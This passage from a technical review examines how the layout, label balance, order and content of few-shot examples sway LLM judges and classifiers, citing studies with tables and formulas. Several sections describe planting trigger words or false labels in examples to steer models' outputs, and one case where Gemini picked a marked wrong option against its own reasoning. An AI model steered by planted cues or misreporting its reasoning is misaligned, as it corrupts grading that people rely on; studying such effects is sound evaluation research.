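| Knowledge QA | 137 | 0.5459 | 0.4823 | −0.71 | 0.48 |
| Search QA | 121 | 0.8140 | 0.8380 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Title generation | 231 | 0.5729 | 0.6815 | 1.92 | 0.055 |

None of the four differences reaches the 5% level, although title generation comes close.

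This version of the test is too cautious because it treats the samples as independent, but the same answers were graded under both formats. An answer that is hard to grade under one format tends to be hard under the other, so the two correlations share part of their chance variation, which cancels when we compare them. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García-Pérez, 2024) describes ten tests for this situation. In one of them, by the statistician James Steiger, the paired statistic equals the independent one divided by $\sqrt{1-c}$, where $c$ grows as the two runs agree more.

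The paper does not report how closely the two runs agreed. If their final scores for titles correlated at 0.5, $c$ would be about 0.31 and $z$ would rise from 1.92 to 2.3. A correlation of about 0.25 would be enough for $z$ to pass 1.96. Sentiment analysis would also pass if its two runs correlated at about 0.95, which is plausible because each run correlates with people's scores more closely than that. The other two tasks would pass only if their runs were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.9 for knowledge QA and about 0.97 for search QA.

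Steiger's formula assumes that both runs are compared with the same human scores, which is doubtful for titles. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in their paper on the *cocor* software for comparing correlations, use separate tests for pairs of correlations with no variable in common. Those tests need the correlations between each run's scores and both sets of human scores, between the two runs, and between the two sets. None of the cross-correlations is published, so outsiders cannot properly test the titles task, which has the strongest apparent effect.

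Another weakness is that the ByteDance scores can only be 0, 1 or 2. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out that Fisher's transformation assumes normally distributed data, and García-Pérez found that even the better tests for paired correlations were unreliable with some kinds of non-normal data he tried. The p-values in the table are therefore only approximate.

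The authors could have run a more sensitive test on their own data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences between two models question by question instead of comparing their summary figures. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a gap must be 11 percentage points to reach the 5% significance level in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired test. Pairing and also averaging repeated attempts at each problem reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

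### What else differed between the two formats

Even a clearly significant difference would not show that layout caused it, because the standard examples also had fewer contrast words. The study has no run that pairs a common pattern with the original contrast words, or the original pattern with fewer contrast words, so the results can't show which change affected the verdicts.

The content of the examples may have changed as well, because it is hard to rewrite an explanation in a new pattern without altering what it says. In the earlier example about an electric car's price and range, the rewritten explanation no longer begins with "But", and it also shows the judge how to check a response against each part of a request, which a judge could learn from in any layout.

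The paper also does not say whether both sets contained the same cases, or whether both were revised equally often against the eval set. If the standard set was revised more often, it may simply have had better examples. The runs may also have used different models, since the paper does not say which of its three GPT-4 versions graded which run. Any of these differences could shift the results for a label in the same direction on both the eval set and the test set.

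Rewriting a judge's prompt can unintentionally change its verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better, using two prompts that meant the same thing but differed in framing and structure. The majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The prompts contained no examples, so this result concerns only how the instructions were written.

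Noise between runs is another problem. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Yagubyan also repeated identical comparisons 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. He had chosen pairs of answers that were close in quality, which makes verdicts less stable. Two small open-weight judges were steadier in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), giving identical scores in 97.3% and 92.3% of repeated evaluations.

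Noise in single verdicts can largely cancel out in a total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a judge with no changes moved its overall score by only about a point, although 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. So the larger shifts in the ByteDance counts, such as the 41 extra flags on titles, are unlikely to be noise of this kind, though the small changes in correlation on sentiment analysis and search QA could be.

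The study also compares only one arbitrary set of examples per label with one standard set, so it cannot show how well the result carries over to other examples. Grading more answers would not help. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation due to the choice of prompt and judge does not shrink as the number of items grows. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), for example, which tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, changing the format of the judge's prompt moved the results for one judge and one evaluated model by more than five percentage points, far more than rerunning the same prompt did. With a second judge and model, the effect differed in size, and on hard queries it also reversed direction.

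## Planted cues in few-shot classification

Other researchers have run better-controlled experiments than the ByteDance comparison, using simpler tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They plant an irrelevant feature in the examples for one label and check whether the model follows it. The models were solving classification or reasoning problems with known answers, not acting as judges. But the experiments test what Zhang and colleagues assume, that a language model will pick up a shortcut from a handful of examples in its prompt.

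### How the experiment works

The researcher adds the same irrelevant feature, called a trigger, to every example with one chosen label. In a set of film reviews, each positive example might end with "This is a shortcut." Two rules now fit the examples equally well: positive reviews praise the film, and positive reviews end with that sentence. The researcher then adds the sentence to negative test reviews, where the two rules give opposite answers.

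Let $A_{\text{original}}$ be the accuracy with ordinary examples and ordinary test items, and $A_{\text{broken}}$ the accuracy with planted examples and test items in which the trigger accompanies a different label. The drop

$$D=A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{broken}}$$

measures how far the model relies on the trigger. A trigger could also lower accuracy simply by making the text odd. To rule this out, researchers can pair the planted examples with ordinary test items, and the ordinary examples with altered test items. If accuracy holds up both times, the model must have learned the link from the examples.

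In the mismatched refusal prompt described earlier, the judge itself writes the trigger, "However", and the answer it grades need not contain the word. In most planted-cue experiments, the trigger is in the text that the model classifies. These experiments provide evidence about $P(\text{flag}\mid x,w)$ in the earlier formula, which is how strongly an opening commits the judge to a verdict, but not about $P(w\mid x)$, the chance that the judge produces that opening.

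### Words, sentences and styles as triggers

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models. The models labeled reviews as positive or negative in three datasets, and social media posts as offensive or not in a fourth. Each prompt had four examples, and the trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", came at the end of the text. The table averages the OPT results over the four datasets.

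| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop with word trigger (points) | Drop with sentence trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the word trigger, the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the word was steering the model's answers rather than making them random. In the control runs, planted examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test items by less than 5 points.

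Tang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on shortcuts. With the word trigger, the 13B model relies on the shortcut more than the three smaller OPT models, which show no clear trend among themselves. With the sentence trigger, size makes little difference. When the models had to extract a film director's name or a departure date from a sentence, the 13B model lost less accuracy than the 1.3B model in all four comparisons.

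Some of their variations are closer to the layout of a judge's examples. Accuracy still fell noticeably when they used biblical or Shakespearean style as the trigger instead of an inserted word or sentence. Triggers in a fixed position, like "However" in the mismatched refusal prompt, had more effect than triggers in random positions, and triggers at the end of the text had the most effect.

Accuracy fell less as the number of examples rose from two to eight, so judge prompts with only a couple of examples are a greater concern. Surprisingly, in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than triggers in four. The reason is unclear, and the result may not hold for other models. If it does, a single carelessly written example could sway a judge.

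### False patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts

*DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 and on a slightly earlier version of GPT-4 than those in the ByteDance study. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted. Both pairs have the same structure, so structure alone does not determine the answer.

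For each of six such structures, the researchers wrote prompts with 16 correctly labelled examples. In one version, eight examples had the structure and the label "follows", while the other eight were ordinary pairs with the label "does not follow". A second version tied the structure to "does not follow" instead. The test set had 1,000 pairs for each label, all with the structure.

They recorded accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair. A model that always gave the same answer would have an accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 1. The table shows the results for sentences with verbs such as "knew" and "believed", averaged over five random draws of examples.

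| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 gap | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Structure tied to "follows" | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Structure tied to "does not follow" | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

When the structure was tied to "does not follow", GPT-4 gave the same answer almost every time, yet the same examples made GPT-3.5 considerably more accurate. The paper gives the size of each gap but not its direction. One possible explanation that fits all the figures is that GPT-3.5 was already biased toward "follows" and GPT-4 toward "does not follow", and that each set of examples shifted both models toward the label it was tied to. Accuracy would then rise when the examples offset a model's existing bias and fall when they added to it.

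On four of the other five structures, GPT-4's gap was at most 0.01 with either set of examples, so the false pattern did no visible harm. GPT-4 had scored at least 0.95 on those structures without any examples. Shortcuts seem to have mattered mainly where the model was unsure of the answer. If so, they would mislead a judge mainly on borderline answers and unfamiliar criteria.

Wang and colleagues also tested false labels. They took 16 negative film reviews, added a trigger to eight of them and relabelled those eight as positive, so that only the trigger separated the two labels. GPT-4 classified 89% of test reviews as positive when they contained the meaningless token "cf", and 97% when they contained a neutral sentence about watching a film. The rate was 32% for a particular sentence structure and 35% for biblical style. GPT-3.5 followed all four triggers less often, between 10% and 30%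 of the time. GPT-4's accuracy on reviews without a trigger stayed at about 95%, so testing it on ordinary reviews would not have revealed the problem.

When the eight reviews without a trigger were a random mix that kept their true labels, GPT-4 followed the token only 11% of the time and the neutral sentence 38% of the time. A judge's examples are probably more like this milder case, since passing and failing examples differ in answer quality as well as in any accidental pattern. The low rates for structure and style also suggest that a difference in layout would affect verdicts less than a conspicuous word would.

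The evidence on position is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that "cf" worked best at the beginning of a review, but Tang and colleagues had found that it worked best at the end. GPT-4's results varied so much between draws of examples that the ranking of positions is uncertain.

### Hindsight Neglect and later models

False labels are not needed to mislead a model. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. One of the 11 winners, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of gaining 5, and he happens to win. The expected value of the bet is

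$$0.94\times(-50)+0.06\times 5=-46.7\text{ dollars},$$

so the right answer is no, whatever happened afterwards.

The prompt contains ten correctly labelled examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model could answer every one by looking only at the outcome. This pattern does not hold in the 315 test questions. People agreed with the intended answers in all the questions checked, but most of the language models did not. The smallest models guessed roughly at random, and larger ones scored below chance because they could find the misleading pattern and apply it.

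The trend eventually reversed. GPT-4 did well on the task, and Google's PaLM got worse with size and then better again. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same reversal on six of the 11 winning tasks with a PaLM model of 540 billion parameters. They suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If it is right, a stronger judge could be either more or less prone to a given shortcut, depending on how hard the grading is for it.

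More recent experiments often use a black square as the cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes one in which the square marks the correct option in every multiple-choice example and a wrong option in the final question. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested the square and six other cues on three models trained to reason at length, from the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Although these models reasoned before answering, the cues generally changed 10% to 30% of their answers, compared with 1% to 5% from randomness and small changes in the prompt. Some models resisted particular cues.

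A black square next to an option looks like an answer key. In one response, Gemini calculated that option A was correct but chose the marked option, reasoning that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples. Its mistake was more about what the user wanted than about which answer was right. A judge could make a similar mistake if every failing example in its prompt had the same unusual form.

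Researchers were still using both tests in 2026. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) includes the Hindsight Neglect data among its tests of bias. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used the squares on Gemma and Llama models. The models often answered all the examples before the real question, so software that read only the first line recorded the wrong answer. Fixing this lowered the original Gemma model's average score from 0.596 to 0.546. The same error could occur in a similar test on a judge, so it is worth checking that the software reads the right verdict.

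### Leaning toward one label

The labels of the examples can also bias a model without any trigger. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in its examples (majority-label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recency bias could be the stronger of the two. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the smallest GPT-3 model tested called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half of the test reviews were positive. With other sets of examples, reordering alone moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

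The label words can also bias predictions. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how common the words are in the model's training text.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean and then removes it. The researcher keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the test item with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. Let $\hat{\mathbf p}_{\text{cf}}$ be the probabilities that the model gives for this content-free input, and $\hat{\mathbf p}$ its probabilities for a real item. The corrected scores are

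$$\hat{\mathbf q}=\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf W\hat{\mathbf p}+\mathbf b),\qquad \mathbf W=\operatorname{diag}(\hat{\mathbf p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1},\quad \mathbf b=\mathbf 0.$$

The method divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for the empty input. Softmax then turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order, and the method chooses the label with the highest score.

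In one of the paper's prompts, "N/A" came out as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose the model then rates a real review as 55% positive and 45% negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.89 | 1.18 |

The correction changes the verdict from positive to negative. With two labels, the method is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

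To calibrate a model, Zhao and colleagues averaged its probabilities on three empty inputs. On a news-topic task with four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. It helped much less where the model was already accurate, as on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. In a few cases, accuracy fell slightly.

Calibration can correct a judge's bias when it is the same for every item, but a shortcut affects only the items that trigger it. Calibration also works poorly when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. If the explanation makes the judge 99% sure of REFUSAL, dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 won't change the verdict, even if an unlucky first word led to it. Judges also usually read long texts, and the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that contextual calibration can fail on multi-sentence tasks if the empty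 input gives a poor estimate of the bias.

### What models take from their examples

Planted-cue experiments add a false link between examples and labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) instead removed the true link by giving the examples random labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models, each with two ways of computing an answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, and most of the examples' benefit remained.

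To find out where that benefit came from, they changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as well as giving no examples, or worse. But for MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from examples, random sentences paired with random labels from the correct set kept 95% of the benefit on classification and 82% on multiple-choice questions.

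In that paper, "format" means only that each text comes with a label, which is much narrower than "layout" as used here. The experiments show that models depend on the form of their examples, but the form never differed between labels.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, because models that hardly use the link between texts and labels should not learn a link between a trigger and a label either. A likely explanation is that a model has already learned what a positive review looks like and can fall back on that when the labels are random. A trigger adds a simple, consistent rule to what the model has learned. Labels do sometimes matter. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial sentences, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which reversed labels substantially hurt performance.

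Newer models seem to benefit even less from examples, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on school and competition problems, with and without worked solutions in the prompt. Strong models usually did as well or better without examples when the scoring software took the answer from the box where the instructions told the models to put it. The software had originally taken the last number in a reply as the answer. Examples had appeared to help on the school problems under that method, mostly because they taught the models to write replies that the software could read.

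Strong models' accuracy also barely changed in most settings when the researchers shuffled the words in the examples' worked solutions or replaced half or all of them with "XXX". Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from intact examples.

Even where accuracy stayed the same, individual answers changed. On 1,319 school problems, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 of the errors were the same. Its answers to 183 problems (14%) went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The study did not compare this with the effect of other small changes to the prompt, so the content of the examples may not be the cause.

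The mathematics results could count against the layout effect, because a judge that ignores its examples cannot be misled by their layout. They also partly fit it, because strong models still copied the form of the reply from the examples, and Zhang and colleagues blame this kind of copying for the effect. Copying the form is mostly harmless in a mathematics problem, because a boxed answer can contain any number. But a judge with mismatched examples has to choose between two forms, each tied to a verdict. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that examples led one model, Ministral-8B, to copy overly simple reasoning, which resembles the ByteDance complaint about short, informal explanations.

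The 2025 results make it plausible that layout still affects a strong judge, but the effect's size can't be estimated from them. A judge may also depend on its examples more than a model solving mathematics problems does, because strong models have already learned a great deal of mathematics but haven't learned a company's own grading labels.

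## Experiments that change a judge's examples

Some studies test judges directly by changing the label balance, order, number or content of the examples in the prompt and checking which verdicts change. None compares different layouts, so they show how strongly examples can influence a judge but not how much layout contributes.

### The share of accepted examples

Ahmad and colleagues' experiment on label balance is the best controlled of these. A video model answered questions about short clips using frames from them. The judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and wrote no explanation. Its verdict was whichever of "Yes" or "No" it gave the higher probability as the next word.

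Each prompt had four examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. Of the four sets of examples, one had one Yes verdict, two had two, and one had three. To check the judge's verdicts, two people graded 200 answers from the NExT-QA dataset, where most questions concern causes or timing, and 200 from MSVD-QA, where most reference answers are single words. Another language model settled the two graders' disagreements. The sampled answers were the same under every set of examples, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

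| Dataset | Yes examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | False accepts | False rejects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| | 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| | 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 73 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 61 |
| | 2 of 4, first set | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 74 |
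| | 2 of 4, second set | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 65 |

With three Yes examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people had rejected, and 52 of the 73 on MSVD-QA. With one Yes example, it accepted 33 of those answers on NExT-QA and 31 on MSVD-QA.

The total number of errors barely changed, because the judge also rejected fewer good answers. On NExT-QA, it accepted about 61 more answers with three Yes examples than with the balanced sets, and people had accepted roughly half of those. A developer who looked only at the judge's accuracy would have missed the change.

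The video model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts, so it would have changed a great deal. On the full NExT-QA test set, the score was 82.2% with three Yes examples and averaged 55.4% with the other three sets of examples. On MSVD-QA, the figures were 82.7% and 67.1%. The video model also received the examples in these full runs, so its answers may also have changed. A developer could easily have mistaken the difference in scores for an improvement in the video model.

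### Why the effect went only one way

Three No examples did not make the judge stricter. To see how this could happen, let $m$ be the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" for a given answer when the examples are balanced. The judge accepts the answer if $m>0$. Suppose that extra Yes examples add an amount $b$ to every answer's $m$, and that extra No examples subtract the same amount. The verdicts that change are then

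$$\text{No to Yes: } -b<m\le 0,\qquad\qquad \text{Yes to No: } 0<m\le b.$$

The two effects are the same size only if as many answers lie just below zero as just above it.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers. Yes examples would then strengthen that tendency and turn many borderline rejections into acceptances, while No examples would first have to cancel it. But their figures show little sign of such a tendency. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four comparisons. There are other possible explanations. For example, many answers may have clustered just below the cut-off, or No examples may have less influence than Yes examples. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities, so their data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. They also did not test a prompt with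 four No examples, which might have lowered acceptance.

The set with three Yeses differs from the others in another way. Two of its four questions are about timing and one is about causes, while the other sets have two about causes and one about timing. The authors give three reasons to think that this didn't matter:

- The generated answers were identical, so the questions cannot have had their effect through the video model.
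- Scores differed by only about nine points between types of question, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points.
- In prompts with a single example, acceptance was higher when that example was a Yes, even for a set with the usual mix of questions.

The first reason does not rule out an effect of the questions on the judge. The second concerns the questions being graded, and the type of question in the examples could have a different effect. The third is the most relevant, but the evidence is weak because there were only two Yes and two No examples to compare. Acceptance was higher with a Yes example, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 points on MSVD-QA, but one of the Yes examples gave slightly lower acceptance on NExT-QA than one of the No examples.

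Label balance is still the most likely cause, since it fits the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. But the evidence for the large jump comes from a single set of four examples, used on both datasets, so the second dataset does not show that other sets with three Yeses would have the same effect.

The experiment bears on layout only indirectly. This judge's first word was its verdict, and the examples changed the probability of that word. If a judge writes an explanation first, and the explanations for failing verdicts always open with "However", the balance of labels in the examples might change the probability of "However" in the same way. The planted-cue experiments mostly don't test that probability, which is $P(w\mid x)$ in the earlier formula. Using the same openings for passing and failing explanations would keep the label balance from affecting the verdict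 through the opening word, but the balance could still affect the verdict directly when the judge writes it.

### How much depends on the particular examples

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much results vary with the random choice of examples. With one example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws, a spread of 18 points. On MSVD-QA, the spread was nearly 14 points. The first example they tried raised the NExT-QA rate by 16.1 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which is not statistically significant ($p=0.126$). Part of the spread may come from the video model, which received the same examples.

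Results varied less with larger sets of examples. Apart from the set with three Yeses, the four-example sets stayed within 4.2 points of one another on NExT-QA and 2.1 points on MSVD-QA. One unusual example probably matters less when three others accompany it.

Such variation could explain part of the differences in the ByteDance study, which used only one set of examples per label in each format. But the 18-point spread came from a small judge given one example, so it is weak evidence of how much GPT-4's verdicts would vary when it is given several.

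### Examples and reference answers with scores

Judges that give scores can also be sensitive to a single example. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe using a judge to grade a financial advice assistant at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. When they added one example for a particular score, such as an answer worth 4 points, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted. They give no figures and do not say whether the scores rose or fell.

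Their experiments test the effect of the score attached to a reference answer rather than to a few-shot example. A reference answer responds to the question being graded, while a few-shot example usually responds to a different one. There is therefore more reason to compare the graded answer closely with a reference answer, which may have a larger effect than an example.

Li and colleagues had five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, score answers from 1 to 5. The existing reference answers were all worth 5, so the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write others to match the descriptions of scores 1 to 4. When the reference was worth 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give answers scores close to the reference's. A reference worth 5 did not have this effect, and it produced some of the highest correlations with human scores.

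Even a top-scoring reference changed 35% to 49% of individual scores compared with prompts that had no reference, depending on the judge and the dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% on both datasets. A cosmetic edit, writing the scale in Roman numerals, changed about 16% of GPT-4o's scores.

The experiment changed the reference answer and its attached score together. A reference labeled 2 was also a worse answer than one labeled 4, so the judge could have been following the number, the quality of the text or both. Attaching different scores to the same reference would have separated the two effects.

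In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), language models reviewed scientific papers after receiving a suggested score from 1 to 4 but no worked example. Their final score matched the suggestion in 32% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. A reviewer that ignored the suggestion and gave each paper a fixed score from 1 to 4 would have matched it 25% of the time. The suggestion had some influence, but the models seldom just copied it.

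### Prompts with many examples

If a judge is sensitive to one unusual example, adding more examples could make it steadier. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to 512 examples. For each prompt size, GPT-4o rated another model's solutions to 200 school mathematics problems twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how many solutions received the same rating both times.

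| Examples in the prompt | Same rating both times, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 82 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 8 | 109 |
| 16 | 137 |
| 64 | 143 |
| 256 | 147 |
| 512 | 143 |

Most of the improvement in consistency came between 4 and 16 examples. Using only a few examples barely improved it, and using just one may have slightly reduced it. Examples helped only if they included a rating and an explanation, and adding more questions and answers without them had little effect.

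Greater consistency doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, and the study had no human ratings for comparison. Song and colleagues instead had GPT-4o compare explanations written with and without examples, and it preferred those written with many examples. But GPT-4o had also produced the ratings and explanations in the examples, by grading similar solutions without examples. The long prompts may therefore have reinforced its existing grading tendencies, including its biases.

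The experiment varied the number of examples but not their layout. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than explanations written by several people. A judge given sixteen examples with mismatched openings might become more consistent only because it learns the shortcut more firmly.

Two other studies found modest benefits from more examples. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), adding 20 examples to a prompt that had none raised GPT-4o's score on a set of classification tasks from 0.483 to 0.523 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.487 to 0.515. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples while keeping equal numbers of passes and fails. GPT-4o checked school biology answers against ten yes-or-no criteria, each with its own prompt and examples.

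In that study, the number of examples mattered most for partly correct answers. On answers that met four to six of the criteria, GPT-4o disagreed with a human expert on an average of 3.0 to 3.5 criteria when given two examples, and 2.2 to 2.8 when given ten. A second expert disagreed with the first on an average of at most 0.5. On fully correct answers, GPT-4o was nearly perfect even with two examples. This fits the planted-cue results, in which examples seemed to matter most when the model was unsure of the answer.

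### Symbol bias

Song and colleagues also describe "symbol bias", a tendency to favour a label such as A over B regardless of what it stands for. They asked models to pick one of two symbols at random. When the options were A and B in that order, GPT-4o chose A 73% of the time. GPT-4o's choices depended more on the symbol than on its position, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose whichever symbol came last.

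When a judge compares two answers, researchers often swap their order to cancel a preference for the first or second position. But if the first answer is always called A, swapping the answers doesn't show whether the judge prefers the position or the letter. Song and colleagues therefore compared each pair four times, putting each answer in each position under each letter, and combined the results.

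Symbol bias does not depend on examples, but it could be mistaken for an effect of them. In the sample prompt by Zhang and colleagues, A means that a fault is present and B means that it is not. If GPT-4 were biased toward A, as GPT-4o is, it would flag too many faults however its examples were laid out. Swapping the meanings of the letters in the instructions and in every example would reveal this bias.

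### Example order in Austrian school essays

Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, varied the order of a judge's examples. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded 101 school-leaving exams on the Austrian scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Before grading the exams, it predicted the grades for a series of sample essays, receiving the correct grades for each essay before going on to the next.

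The judge graded the exams too harshly when the samples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Both results fit the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. Mixing the order did not solve the problem, because the judge then did worse on the good and bad essays. The researchers kept the best-to-worst order, which had given the most stable results.

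They give no numbers for these effects, which they saw in trial runs on a few essays. Most of their numerical results come from a single run, and only one person graded each exam. So the study is evidence that order affects judges, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

The choice of sample essays seems to have mattered as well. With three samples (best, average and worst), 25.7% of the final grades matched the human grade. With five samples, one for each grade, 22.5% did. With no samples, 20.8% did, and the judge never gave the top grade. The three-sample and five-sample prompts differed in both the number and content of their samples, so we can't tell which made the difference.

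### Examples with and without a grading guide

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* that the prompt's content affected how strict the judges were. They had six models grade students' written answers to 36 questions in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. The full prompt included a rubric, listing the criteria and the points for each, and up to ten answers that teaching assistants had graded.

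The judges were too lenient when given the examples but no rubric, and too strict when given the rubric but no examples. Their grades came closest to the teaching assistants' when they had both. As with label balance, accuracy hardly reflected these differences, since the judges marked a similar share of criteria correctly in all three versions.

Poličar and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough for simple questions, because most students' answers resemble one of them. Answers to harder questions vary more, and examples alone worked noticeably worse on those questions. Another possible reason for the leniency is that most of the examples were good answers. Students averaged over 80% on all but the hardest questions. The researchers chose examples to cover different combinations of satisfied criteria, which should have added weaker answers, but they do not report how many good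 and weak examples they used.

### Choosing examples near the boundary between scores

*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE, a newer method that tries to find better examples automatically. It favours pairs of answers that look alike but have different scores, because they show the judge where the boundary between those scores lies. For example, two answers about electric charge might use nearly the same words, while only one gives the cause that the rubric asks for.

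GUIDE tries many sets of 4 to 16 examples and keeps the set that leads the judge to grade a separate group of answers most accurately. It then has GPT-4o-mini write new explanations of why the answer in each available example deserves its score and not the one above or below. The search and the rewriting alternate for five rounds.

The table compares the accuracy of a GPT-4o-mini judge under three methods. BRIDGE also searches for accurate sets of examples but does not look for boundary cases.

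| Task | Examples as supplied | BRIDGE | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Teacher education | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Much of the gain came simply from searching for good examples. GUIDE's further advantage over BRIDGE amounts to only about six of the roughly 140 answers in the chemistry test sets and about nine of the roughly 185 in the teacher education test sets.

The study varied the answers and explanations in the examples. It is relevant to layout because GUIDE's explanations differ systematically by score. Under its instructions, explanations for the lowest score are supposed to describe what is missing from the answer, while those for the highest describe what makes it sufficient. A judge could learn to associate "missing" with a low score, much as it could learn to associate "However" with a fault. Chu and colleagues did not test explanations with matched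 wording, so the benefit of better examples could be hiding any harm from this pattern. Still, the gains show that explanations can differ between scores without making a judge worse overall.

### Tests on newer judges

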